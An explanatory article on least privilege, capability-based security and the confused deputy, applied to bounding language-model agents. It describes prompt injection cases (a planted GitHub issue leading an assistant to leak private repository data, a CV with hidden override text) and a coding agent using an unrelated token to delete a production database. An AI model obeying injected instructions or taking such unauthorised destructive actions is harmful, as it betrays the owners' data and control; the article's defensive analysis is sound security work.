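# Least Privilege and Capability-Based Security for Bounding AI Agents

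## Least privilege, protection systems and language-model agents

Least privilege is the computer security principle that every program and user should have only the access their job requires. A payroll program, for example, needs the salary file but not the mail server. Under capability-based security, a program gets access by holding specific references that it cannot forge, not merely by running under a particular user's account. Both ideas come from the 1960s and 1970s, when people began sharing computers and needed protection from each other. Engineers have recently returned to them for language-model agents, programs in which a language model reads mail, edits code or spends money on somebody's behalf. They hope that narrow access will limit the harm an agent can do, whatever goes on inside the model.

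### The access matrix

The standard model of a protection system is a table called the access matrix. *Protection* (Lampson, 1971) used it to describe the many unrelated mechanisms of the day in the same terms. Each row represents a subject, which is a user or running program that may request access to something, and each column represents a resource, such as a file, a terminal or another program. Each cell lists the subject's permissions, meaning what it may do to that resource. Lampson called subjects "domains" and resources "objects".

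Take a small project on GitHub, a site where programmers keep code in "repositories" and discuss bugs and requests in threads called "issues". Its matrix might look like this:

| | Issues of the public repository | Code of the public repository | Private repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Owner** | read, write | read, write | read, write |
| **Visitor** | read, write | read | nothing |
| **Coding assistant** | read | nothing | nothing |

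Real systems do not store the whole matrix, since most of its cells are empty. It can be stored by column, with each resource keeping an access control list of who may use it and how. When a request comes in, the system works out who is asking and looks for that name on the list. The matrix can also be stored by row, with each subject carrying its own entries. Each entry is a capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as "an unforgeable ticket" to the thing it names.

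In writing about AI, "capability" nearly always means something a model can do, such as write working code or find a security hole, rather than a ticket. A model's skill doesn't determine which tickets it holds, so even a weak model may hold tickets to everything. The documentation of the Model Context Protocol, a standard through which many agents reach their tools, uses "capability" in two senses on one page. A server declares a "tools capability", meaning that it supports that feature of the protocol. Further down, the page warns that an identifier for, say, a shopping basket "is a name, not a capability", meaning a ticket. It is simplest to keep "capability" for the ticket and to call what a model can do its ability.

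### The principles of 1975

Lampson wrote that designers first put protection into computers to keep "one user's malice or error from harming other users", and then noticed that the same reasons applied between programs. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder reported that penetration exercises on a large number of general-purpose systems had all ended with users getting information they had no right to. Because no one knew how to build a system without flaws, they offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious.

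"The Protection of Information in Computer Systems" lists least privilege as its sixth design principle. Every program and every user should operate "using the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The main reason the paper gives is that this limits the damage from an accident or error, and that sentence does not mention attackers. Least privilege also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, which makes unintended or improper uses of a privilege less likely. If someone does misuse a privilege, investigators have fewer programs to audit because fewer programs held it.

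Their paper opens with an airline example that applies the principle to people. A reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent can also print the passenger list for a flight. The airline might withhold the list from the reservation agent so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management. The reservation agent's job does not require the list, which is reason enough to withhold it even if nobody suspects the agent of anything.

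Four of the other principles bear directly on agents.

*Fail-safe defaults* means that the system refuses access unless a rule grants it. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for this over a list of prohibitions because mistakes are easier to notice. If a designer forgets to grant something, a user soon complains, whereas a forgotten prohibition may go unnoticed in normal use.

*Complete mediation* means checking that every access to every resource is authorized. This requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Reusing the result of an earlier check is suspect, because the system must update that result when the authority changes.

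*Separation of privilege* means that a lock requiring two keys is better than one that requires only one key. When different people or programs hold the two keys, no single failure opens the lock.

*Psychological acceptability* means that protection must be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. Users who have to translate what they want into a very different specification language will make errors.

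The paper illustrates two of its principles with military examples. For least privilege, it uses the "need-to-know" rule, under which a person sees a secret only if the work requires it. For separation of privilege, it uses a nuclear weapon that fires only when two different people both give the correct command. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that the principles "serve best as warnings" rather than as absolute rules. A design that breaks one may be in trouble and should be examined.

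Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 design principles have not aged equally well. Smith (2012) found that least privilege, fail-safe defaults and separation of privilege had held up well, and that almost all of a dozen recent textbooks included least privilege. Complete mediation had weakened because networks spread decisions across firewalls, mail filters and antivirus products, none of which has enough information to decide alone. Designers praised psychological acceptability but gave it up because of cost. Agents again make complete mediation and psychological acceptability hard to maintain.

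### How an agent acts

A language model by itself only produces text. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) defines agentic computing as a model working with computer systems on a person's behalf by calling tools repeatedly in a loop. In outline, an ordinary program surrounding the model gives it the user's request and a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of its arguments. The model replies with a tool call, which names one tool and gives values for its arguments, for instance "list the issues" with the name of a repository. The program passes the call to a server, which carries it out using whatever credential the server has and sends back the result. The model reads the result and picks the next call, and the loop repeats until the task is finished.

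The Model Context Protocol recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a tool call.

An agent's row of the access matrix is hard to fill in because there is no finished program to inspect. The agent works out its steps as it goes, from a plain-language request and whatever it reads along the way. With a phone app, which does a fixed set of things, an analyst can read the code to see which permissions it needs.

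The other difficulty is what the agent reads. The owner's request and the contents of a web page or an email all reach the model as text. Prompt injection uses instructions hidden in material that an agent reads to redirect what it does. The Record gives the example of a job applicant who puts invisible text in a CV telling the system to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), describes several defences, such as training models to prioritise real instructions over anything in the data that looks like one. It notes that all of these defences try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one.

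An agent needs to act on some of what it reads. It learns how to use a tool, for example, by reading the tool's documentation. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an agent that sets out to summarise one issue, finds that it depends on another, and sensibly summarises both. An injected instruction also reaches the agent through text it reads. The two cases differ in the source of the new instruction and in how far it changes the task, and current agents are poor at identifying the source.

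### Mistake, injection and the agent's own aims

An agent can do harm through its tools by mistake, through prompt injection, or by pursuing aims its owner does not share. Markovic (2026), in *AI coding agents leaked 13,000 internal company screenshots to public GitHub repos*, reported that agents had exposed material from more than 300 organisations, including billing records, apparently by mistake. In prompt injection, the agent follows instructions from someone it should not obey. An agent may also pursue its own aims without any outsider's involvement. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) allows for this by treating the model itself, along with everything it reads, as potentially adversarial. Saltzer and Schroeder considered nearly the same three causes when they recommended two keys as a guard against any single "accident, deception,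 or breach of trust".

A permission check works the same way whether a request comes from a mistake, an attacker or an agent working against its owner. This is a large part of the appeal of least privilege for agents, because nobody has to work out what the model is trying to do before limiting what it can access. Unneeded permissions are still more dangerous in the last two cases, because an agent that makes mistakes will use one only occasionally, whereas an attacker or a hostile agent has a reason to look for one. Saltzer and Schroeder drew a similar distinction. They wrote that many commercial systems of their time had features for preventing mistakes, and that these might stop enough accidents that any remaining breach was probably deliberate, but that it would still be wrong to claim such systems provided any security.

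### A coding assistant and its token

Parkinson and colleagues give an everyday example in which a programmer connects a coding assistant to GitHub through GitHub's own tool server and asks for a summary of the open issues in one repository. The assistant logs in with a "classic" personal access token, a secret string that stands in for the programmer's password. The token has the `repo` scope, where a scope is a named class of operations that a token allows. The task requires two read-only tools, but the token makes about 40 tools available, 16 of which can write, in every repository the programmer can reach. In the matrix above, the assistant should have the permissions in the bottom row, but this token gives it the owner's.

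Part of the problem is that the scopes are coarse. GitHub's documentation for the tool server (2026) lists `repo` as the required scope both for listing issues and for opening a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into a repository's code. In January, GitHub (2026) announced that the server would hide any tool that a classic token's scopes do not cover. This helps when a token lacks `repo`, but it cannot separate reading an issue from proposing new code, because one scope covers both. The server also has a read-only setting that removes the write tools even if the configuration enables them, but the assistant could still read every private repository.

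GitHub (2022) introduced narrower, "fine-grained" tokens with more than 50 separate permissions. The user sets each permission to no access, read, or read and write, so a token can allow reading issues and nothing more. The user can also limit the token to chosen repositories. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* recommends fine-grained tokens wherever possible but lists things they cannot yet do, such as contribute to a public repository where the user is not a member, or work across several organisations at once. Programmers who need one of these functions may go back to the classic token, which grants broader access.

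*GitHub MCP Exploited* (Invariant Labs, May 2025) showed how the extra access can expose private data. The security company set up a demonstration account with one public repository and several private ones. In the public repository, where any visitor can post an issue, the researchers planted one containing instructions for the agent. Posing as the account's owner, they asked an assistant running on Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, to look at the open issues. The assistant read the planted issue, collected information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request on the public one, including the name of a private project, the owner's salary and the owner's plan to move to South America.

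This attack was staged, and Invariant Labs sells defences against such attacks, so its account may be partly salesmanship, but the mechanism is clear. The attack did not break GitHub's access checks, because the token permitted both the reading and the pull request. Invariant Labs therefore located the fault in the overall arrangement rather than in the server's code, and concluded that GitHub could not fix it alone. The desktop application does provide a form of separation of privilege, since by default it asks the user to confirm each tool call. According to Invariant Labs, however, many users choose "always allow" and stop watching, so the safeguard fails for lack of psychological acceptability.

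The problem persisted after a year of warnings. *GitLost* (Levi, 2026) described an attack of the same kind on GitHub's own Agentic Workflows. An outsider without credentials could extract data from an organisation's private repositories by posting an issue in a public one.

Parkinson and colleagues judge that a fine-grained token with read access to the one repository would have prevented the 2025 attack. This seems right, because although the planted instruction would still have reached the model, and the model might have tried to follow it, the token would not have let it read the private repositories or open the pull request. A misleading summary is about the worst result that would have been possible through GitHub. The difficulty is that the programmer may next ask for a fix to a failing build, which needs permission to write code, and then for work on a different repository.

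## Permission versus authority

A token that lets a coding assistant write to one repository may let it do much more than write. Suppose the project has a build server that runs whatever code arrives. The assistant can commit a script, and the server will run it with the server's own passwords and network access. The assistant's row of the access matrix shows only write access to the repository, because the build server's access is listed in a different row. To find out what the assistant can bring about, a reviewer has to read both rows and know what the build server does with new code.

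Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* (2003) distinguishes permission from authority. A permission is a direct right to perform an operation on a resource. Authority is every effect that a subject can cause, whether directly or through other programs and people. In the paper's example, Alice may read the password file on a Unix computer and Bob may not, but Alice sends Bob copies. Bob therefore has the authority to read the file without having permission. That authority depends partly on the arrangement of permissions (Alice may read the file and may talk to Bob) and partly on Alice's behaviour, since she could stop sending copies.

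Miller and Shapiro adapted the distinction between permission and authority from Bishop and Snyder's *The Transfer of Information and Authority in a Protection System* (1979). In "de jure" acquisition, a user gets information by using a direct right to it. In "de facto" acquisition, the user gets it without necessarily having that right, usually with somebody's help. For example, Charlie copies a private file into a mailbox he shares with Baker, and Baker reads it there. Bishop and Snyder point out that the copy may be incomplete and will not show later changes, so reading it is not quite as good as having permission to read the original. They dealt only with information, whereas Miller and Shapiro's "authority" covers any effect, including a build server deleting something because of what an AI assistant committed.

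Saltzer and Schroeder tell designers to minimise "privileges", but Miller and Shapiro note that this could mean either permissions or authority. To minimise permissions, an administrator can go through each row of the matrix and remove the entries that the job does not need. Minimising authority also requires asking what other programs will do for the subject. The assistant with the build server would have only the permissions it needs, but it could still have far more authority than it needs. An audit based on permissions can miss people for the same reason. Miller and Shapiro discuss a 1984 proposal to give a security officer a list of everyone with permission to reach a compromised object, but that list would omit a person in Bob's position. Least authority, meaning least privilege applied to authority, is the version that matters for limiting harm.

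### Copying a file

Miller and Shapiro compare two Unix commands that copy a file. The first is `cp foo.txt bar.txt`. The shell, the program that reads the user's commands, passes the two file names to `cp` as text, and `cp` has to find and open the files itself. Because the user could type any file names, `cp` must be able to open any file that the user can. The least authority that lets `cp` work is therefore all of the user's authority over files.

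The second command is `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`. The shell opens both files and passes them to `cat`, which never receives their names. On an ordinary Unix system, `cat` still runs with all of the user's authority, but it needs only the two open files, so a different system could remove all its other authority and the copy would still work. The minimum authority a task needs therefore depends on how the request refers to its resources.

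An agent's file tool usually takes a file name and opens the file itself, as `cp` does. When the user writes "summarise report.txt", the model puts that name into a tool call. The tool has ambient authority, meaning that it can open a file just by naming it, because the account it runs under has access. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to systems built on the Model Context Protocol, gives the example of a file tool with access to a user's whole home directory when it needs only one project folder.

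To work like `cat`, the program around the model would open the report first and give the model a tool that takes no file name and returns only that file's contents. The model would then have no tool for following an injected instruction to read the user's passwords. This is easy when the user has already picked the file. If the user asks the agent to find a bug, nobody knows in advance which files it must read, so the program would have to give it access to the whole project folder, which is still far less than access to the home directory.

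Taking a permission away from a coding agent does not always reduce its authority. Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace or reading a file of credentials, and worked out who could bring about each one in three coding agents. OpenCode's planning mode stops the main agent from using the ordinary editing tool. The agent could still bring about the same 537 outcomes as in normal mode, because it kept the command line and could hand work to other agents that had it. Gemini CLI's planning mode removes the command line, and the number of outcomes its agent could bring about fell from 552 to 76. These counts are not weighted by how serious each outcome is, and they are minimums because the researchers may have missed some routes.

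### Bounds from arrangement and from behaviour

In general, no one can predict whether Bob will read the password file. Miller and Shapiro note that one can still calculate a conservative bound, where the result is either "no" or "maybe".

An arrangement-only bound uses only the permissions. The analyst draws a graph of who can reach whom and assumes that every program will do anything the rules permit. If no path leads from the file to Bob, the file's contents cannot reach Bob, however badly the programs behave. If a path exists, they might. A partially behavioural bound also uses knowledge of what some of the programs do, which rules out some of the flows that the permissions alone leave possible.

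Miller and Shapiro illustrate the difference with a one-way channel. A customer, Cassie, wants a program with secret clearance to send numbers to a program with top-secret clearance, with nothing coming back. She writes one small object that stores a number and another that returns it, then gives the first to the sender and the second to the receiver. Based on the graph alone, the sender might be able to pass along a reference to itself, which the receiver could use to reply. But a few lines of code restrict the storing object to integers, so the sender cannot pass a reference through it. Several authors had concluded that capability systems could not enforce one-way communication, and Miller and Shapiro attribute the mistake to analysing the graph without the code.

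### Relying on an agent's behaviour

One might argue that agents are so unpredictable that only arrangement-only bounds are safe. An agent's next step depends on text that an attacker may have written, and nobody can read a model's weights the way Cassie can read her few lines of code.

This is right for the model itself. Miller and Shapiro recommend arrangement-only analysis for potential adversaries, and an agent that reads outside material should count as one. A model that refuses most injected instructions makes harm less frequent but does not rule it out. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) treats the model as untrusted and finds that a default runtime fails against all four main threats that arise when agents delegate work to each other. Three of four popular frameworks come with no confinement.

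However, an ordinary program can stand between the model and the mail server and send messages only to people in the user's address book. A bound that relies on this program's code requires no assumptions about the model.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) tested a checker of this sort by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the first legitimate one, as if the attacker already controlled the model. The results therefore did not depend on whether the model would resist or obey the attack. On AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks with planted attacks, the share of attempts that got data out fell from between 75% and 100% to zero in all four areas tested. The checker relied partly on a list of actions that must not occur together in one session, and Muruaga's proof that it works assumes that the list is complete. Comparing actions with the declared task reduced destructive actions from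 38.6% to 4.0% and manipulation from 90.5% to 12.1%. The remainder is probably hard to remove, because an attack can use the same kinds of action as the task. The checks also lowered the agent's success rate on legitimate tasks by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other.

People also need to understand the program that enforces the bound. Chen and colleagues found that filters in Codex and OpenCode, which were meant to send risky commands for approval, missed some commands with the same effect. Codex also had a sandbox, which limits what any command can reach, and this still stopped the agent from deleting files outside the workspace without the user's approval. OpenCode had no such sandbox, so its agent could delete them. The same shell command can be written in many ways, so a filter that tries to recognise risky commands is a weak bound. It seems best to assume that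 the model may do anything its tools allow, and to use behavioural bounds only for programs small enough to check.

### What an analyst can decide in advance

Permissions also change over time, as when an owner shares a file. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) studied an access matrix and a fixed set of commands that change it. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and resources. Their "safety" question is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell that did not have it before. They advise first removing the subjects trusted not to pass the right on, since otherwise the answer is trivially "unsafe".

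"Protection in Operating Systems" (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proves that no algorithm can decide, for every protection system, whether a particular right can leak. The proof simulates a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer with a long tape, in the access matrix, which records each subject's rights. Each subject stands for one square of the tape. The rights that a subject holds over itself record the symbol on that square and, if the machine is currently there, the machine's state. The commands carry out the machine's steps, so a particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can decide, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach its final state, so none can decide for every protection system whether a right can leak. For at least one fixed set of commands, no algorithm can answer the question for every starting matrix.

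It may still be possible to establish whether a particular protection system is safe, though people often take this result to mean that nobody ever can. Miller and Shapiro complain about this misreading, and Harrison and colleagues warn against it in the 1976 paper, where they compare the problem to checking programming language grammars for ambiguity. No algorithm can tell whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but people can still write a grammar for a particular language and prove that it is unambiguous.

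Tripunitara and Li's *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited* identifies two errors in the 1976 paper that don't affect its main result. Tripunitara and Li also describe a small system in which it is easy to tell whether anyone can gain the right to read a file. Alice owns one file. The rules let subjects create and destroy things and transfer ownership, but an owner can grant the right to read a file only if the owner already has that right. Nobody has it at the start, so nobody can ever get it.

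Some restrictions make the question decidable for a class of systems. Harrison and colleagues gave an algorithm for systems in which each command makes only one change, but they considered such systems too limited to be interesting. If commands cannot create anything new, the question is PSPACE-complete, so answering it probably takes exponential time in the worst case.

Safety is much easier to decide in the take-grant model, which represents a system as a graph whose arrows carry rights. A subject with the "take" right over another can take any right the other holds, and a subject with the "grant" right over another can give it any right of its own. Subjects can also create new things and give up rights. Bishop explains in *Theft of Information in the Take-Grant Protection Model* that an algorithm can decide safety in time proportional to the size of the graph, even if subjects may create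 any number of new things. Bishop and Snyder found an equally fast test for whether information can travel by de facto transfers. These tests are fast partly because the model's rules are so simple that they cannot express, for instance, that a subject may pass on its right to read but not its right to write.

The same limits apply to written policies for agents. According to *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), if policies may use two counters with no upper limit, no algorithm can tell for every policy whether it would ever block anything. A program can still enforce such a policy one action at a time, and the paper describes a narrower class of policies that can be checked in advance.

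### Modest permissions spread over several agents

Suppose the small GitHub project now uses two agents, each with permissions that suit its job:

| | Can read | Can write |
|---|---|---|
| **Bug-fixing agent** | private repository | shared notes |
| **Newsletter agent** | shared notes | public website |

If the bug-fixing agent puts private code in the notes, the newsletter agent can publish it. Every individual permission check succeeds, even though neither agent has permission both to read the private code and to publish. The notes play the same role as Bishop and Snyder's mailbox.

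The same thing can happen within a single agent. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) describes an agent with one server that fetches web pages and another that reads files. Hidden instructions on a page lead the agent to read a local file and send it out. The harm is visible only when the calls are viewed together, because each looks valid on its own. Splitting the servers between two agents would help only if the agents could not influence each other.

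Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to look for such combinations before anyone switches the agents on. The analyst first arranges the company's resources in a tree and measures how far apart two of them are:

distance = F × 2^−(2D + 1)

D is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit that contains both resources, and F is a sensitivity factor between 1 and 2. With F at 1.75, two resources in different parts of finance are about 0.055 apart, a finance resource and an engineering resource are about 0.219 apart, and two resources that have only the company in common are 0.875 apart.

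The analyst then draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write something the second reads, or if the two can talk directly, provided the distance between their permissions exceeds a chosen threshold. Direct conversation creates arrows in both directions, because the agent that receives a task sends back a reply, which may contain instructions. An agent's "effective autonomy" is its own permissions plus those of every agent it can reach by following arrows. The design fails if any agent's effective autonomy spans too great a distance, if the company has not approved one of the arrows, or if two agents could collude.

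In one of Parisel's examples, a requesting agent writes evidence to a queue, and a deciding agent reads it to decide whether to release a file to the requester. Both agents have an effective span of about 0.219, well below the limit of 0.5. The analysis still flags them because the requester can influence the agent that controls its access.

This arrangement-only bound will produce false alarms, because an arrow means that influence is possible even if data has never gone that way. Parisel demonstrates the method on an invented company, so the number of false alarms at a real one is unknown. The method also ignores the order of events, and the distance measure treats reading a resource the same as deleting it.

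Adding agents does not necessarily add checks. Chen and colleagues found that an assistant created by Codex's main assistant had the same authority as its parent, so creating it added another agent that could act alone. A reviewer does add a check if its approval is necessary. When Codex asked for approval, 279 of the 597 outcomes it could bring about required the user as well as the assistant. Its "full access" mode added only two outcomes, but it let the assistant bring about all 599 without the user's approval.

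How hard these analyses are depends on what the agents can do. *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) shows that working out what a group of agents can reach, given what each one holds, is equivalent to evaluating simple if-then rules, which a computer can do quickly. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) considers agents that pass messages and change what they store. Each agent is simple enough to check completely in constant time, but checking the whole system is PSPACE-complete, the same difficulty that Harrison and colleagues found for systems that cannot create anything. With no limit on the number of agents, the problem becomes undecidable.

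A system can also check the combined result when an agent is about to use it. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Deny Without Disabling*, tested this on information that several agents had combined. The check reduced the share of prohibited uses that went through from 86.0% to zero, and the agents could still supply everything they were authorised to supply.

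## Capabilities and the confused deputy

When the shell passes an open file to `cat`, `cat` receives the file together with the right to read it. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed a general form of this in *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), the paper that introduced the term "capability". In their design, each running program has a list of capabilities, each of which points to one thing, such as a segment of memory, and specifies what the program may do with it. The program refers to the thing by its position in the list, not by a name that any other program could type. It can also start a second program and give it only some of its own capabilities, for instance to test code that may contain errors.

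### The compiler and the billing file

In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy recalls thinking that capabilities were tidy but perhaps not necessary. An accident in about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, convinced Hardy that they were necessary.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Anyone running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare's engineers later changed the compiler to record which language features people used, in a file called STAT in the same directory. To allow this, they gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX. The billing records were also there, in a file called BILL. A user who had learned this name gave it to the compiler as the debugging output file. Because the compiler had the license, the operating system let it open BILL for writing, and the debugging output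 overwrote the billing records.

The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to BILL, and the compiler could. The user presumably had no such right, but the operating system didn't consider the user's rights. It received a file name from the compiler, with nothing to show who had chosen it.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but that directory did not exist under that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some users could legitimately write there. It could refuse to write to BILL in particular, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and someone would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

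Least privilege would have saved the billing records, because the compiler's license covered the whole directory when it needed to write only to STAT. But Hardy points out that STAT needs protection too. The compiler has to be able to write to STAT, so a user who named STAT as the debugging file could still destroy the statistics, however narrow the compiler's permissions were.

Tymshare's first solution was a new system call that let the compiler choose between its own authority and the user's. If the compiler tried to open BILL with the user's authority, the request would fail. This worked for the compiler, but some programs needed more than two sources of authority, and other things besides files needed protection. The last time Hardy wrote down the rule for when a program could open a file, it contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

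In a capability system, the compiler would hold a capability for STAT and use it to write the statistics. A user who wanted debugging output would pass the compiler a capability for the output file, which the compiler would use to write it. The user could not pass a capability for BILL without having one, and typing the name "BILL" would have no effect. A user with access to some other file in SYSX could pass a capability for it, and the compiler would need no special rule to accept it.

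A confused deputy is a program that misuses authority it received from one party because another party led it to. Hardy gave the compiler this name because it acted with authority from two parties and could not keep the two separate.

### Ambient authority and the PocketOS deletion

The compiler's license was ambient authority, like the file access that `cp` relies on. Miller, Yee and Shapiro define this in *Capability Myths Demolished* as authority that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a door that opens automatically for anyone allowed through, so nobody carries keys.

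In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, Crane describes how a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of Crane's car rental software company, PocketOS, in April 2026. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it encountered a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data. It found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also allowed deletion of volumes. With a single call that took nine seconds, the agent deleted the production volume and the backups stored with it.

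Railway later recovered the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive speaking to Crane, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026). By then, PocketOS had spent more than a day rebuilding bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

Crane writes that Railway did not offer scoped tokens and that every token could do everything. Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment existed, but admits that the product did not make the choice obvious. Both may be partly right. The tokens Abdelwahab lists are limited in where they work, but only the separate login system for third-party apps appears to limit which operations are allowed. The token Crane wanted, one that could only change domains, may not have been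 available.

The token was not strictly ambient authority, because the agent had to select it and attach it to the request. But the agent relied on ambient authority both to get the token and to use it. It could open the file containing the token, apparently because it ran with the user's general access to files. Once it had the token, it could delete any volume in the account by giving the volume's text identifier. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong, but either way the design should not depend on the agent guessing correctly. If the agent had held references only to the staging environment's resources, a wrong guess could not have led it to delete the production volume.

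Nobody tricked the agent, so this was not a confused deputy. Ambient authority makes both kinds of failure more likely.

### Object capabilities

Later designs joined capabilities to object-oriented programming, in which a program consists of objects that hold data and send each other messages. In the object-capability model, the references between objects are the capabilities, and objects can affect each other only by sending messages along references they hold. Bob, an object, can come to hold a reference to Carol, another object, in four ways:

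- *Initial conditions*: Bob already holds the reference when the system starts.
- *Parenthood*: Bob creates Carol and receives the first reference to the new object.
- *Endowment*: whoever creates Bob already holds a reference to Carol and builds it into Bob.
- *Introduction*: Alice holds references to both Bob and Carol, and sends Bob the one to Carol in a message.

In a capability system, learning an object's name does not give a program access to it. Bill Frantz, a capability programmer, uses Java as an example in a mailing-list post named after the paper *Capability Myths Demolished* (Frantz, 2015). Frantz explains that Java references are already capabilities, but the language's standard library also lets any program open a file or a network connection by name. With those parts of the library removed, a program can reach the file system only if whoever starts it passes in a reference.

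Introduction requires an existing path, since Alice cannot send Bob anything without a reference to Bob. If no path connects two groups of objects, none can appear later, which makes arrangement-only bounds possible.

The rules also require references to be distinct from ordinary data. In 1984, W. E. Boebert argued that capability systems could not stop secrets from leaking downwards. In Boebert's example, Alice, a program with low clearance, has a capability to write to a public file and saves that capability in the file. Bob, a program with high clearance, can then read the file, obtain the capability and use it to write secrets there. Miller and colleagues reply that most capability systems keep capabilities and data apart, so permission to read Alice's data does not let Bob obtain her capabilities. Boebert's argument does hold for capabilities that are just strings of characters, such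 as API tokens like the one in PocketOS's file, because anyone who reads the string can use it.

### Are access control lists and capabilities equivalent?

Miller and colleagues call it a myth that access control lists and capabilities are equivalent. Many textbooks and researchers drew that conclusion from the access matrix, a table of who has access now, which can be stored by column as access control lists or by row as capabilities. Miller and colleagues object that the table leaves out how its entries change and how programs refer to the things they want.

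An access control list points from the resource to the subject. The subject needs a separate way to refer to the resource, usually a shared name such as a file name, and knowing the name does not grant permission. A capability points from the subject to the resource, so one reference both identifies the resource and grants access to it. What happened to the billing file was a result of this difference.

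Access control lists also need names for their subjects. Programs start and stop all the time, so administrators find it easier to list user accounts, which rarely change. Every program Alice runs then tends to have all of her access. In a capability system, each running program can be a separate subject with its own smaller set of references. With lists, whoever controls a resource usually decides who can access it, while in a capability system each program manages the references it holds.

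Jerry Leichter objected on a cryptography mailing list that the paper cheats in two ways. First, it answers complaints about capabilities by pointing to improved versions of them, but does not consider improved versions of access control lists. Leichter recalled that the VMS operating system combined a file's own list with others for the running process, its group and the whole system, so access could depend on the program as well as the user. Second, Leichter thought the paper chose examples that favour capabilities. Other problems, such as deciding who currently belongs to a changing group of workers, favour access control lists.

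Frantz answered that the paper did not extend anything, because engineers had been building object-capability systems since the early 1970s. This is a fair reply about the history, but it does not show that lists cannot improve. The VMS example weakens the claim that lists must treat all of a user's programs alike, and Miller and colleagues themselves describe that limit as one found "in practice". The only thing they mark as impossible for lists is joining name and permission. A system with lists can still add special rules for confused deputies, as Tymshare did, but programmers then have to remember to make each program specify whose authority it is using.

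### What four capability systems showed

Hardy had feared that capabilities would fill most of a computer's storage. KeyKOS, an operating system he helped design, built even its directories and other traditional features out of capabilities. Hardy reports that such systems ran fast and were usually smaller than comparable ones based on access lists, because capabilities replaced many separate mechanisms. KeyKOS could also confine a program so that it could not pass on what it learned. Paul Karger, who had described confinement as a basic weakness of capability systems, acknowledged that KeyKOS achieved it.

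seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that controls everything else, and it uses capabilities for access to all its resources. Its developers produced a computer-checked proof that its C code does what its specification requires. Later proofs covered how the kernel limits what each program can change. These proofs assume, among other things, that the hardware works correctly.

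Capsicum added capabilities to FreeBSD, a version of Unix. A program first opens the files it needs, then enters a mode where it can no longer open anything by a global name. Capsicum's designers adapted the Chromium browser with about 100 lines of code, so existing programs can benefit without a new operating system.

CHERI builds capabilities into the processor. Each pointer, the value a program uses to find something in memory, carries limits on which addresses the program can reach through it and what the program can do there. The hardware marks valid pointers and removes the mark if a program tampers with one. This stops many common bugs, such as reading past the end of a buffer, from exposing neighbouring data.

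### Replacing the compiler with a language model

Capabilities protect agents in the same way only if three premises of Hardy's solution still hold. Suppose Tymshare's compiler were a language model that held one reference to STAT and another to the user's output file.

The first premise is that the program can use only the references it holds. This also holds for an AI agent, because the operating system enforces it regardless of what the model does. The model cannot write to BILL, however persuasive the text in the user's source code is. The premise fails if the model also has a command line with the user's full access, or if the references are strings it can read and copy.

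Hardy's solution also assumes that a request arrives with a reference to the resource it concerns. This is often false for an agent. A user who types "send the report to Priya" supplies a name, not a reference to Priya's mailbox, so the model has to pick a reference from those it holds. An application can let the user select the report and the recipient from a menu and pass those references to the agent, but this doesn't work for names that appear later in a web page or an email, which an attacker can choose.

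The remaining premise is that the program uses each reference for its intended purpose. In an ordinary compiler, one piece of code writes the statistics and another writes the debugging output, and a user's source code cannot make either use the other's reference. The model chooses which reference to use based on its context, which contains both its instructions and the user's source code. Even if the model uses only references it was properly given, a comment in the source code might lead it to copy the contents of STAT into the user's file or write debugging output over STAT.

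Miller and colleagues warn that a program that tries every key it holds until one fits can still become a confused deputy, and they suggest that programs label each key with its purpose. A developer could do the same for a model by writing "for statistics only" beside a reference. But the label would itself be text, and an injected instruction could lead the model to ignore it.

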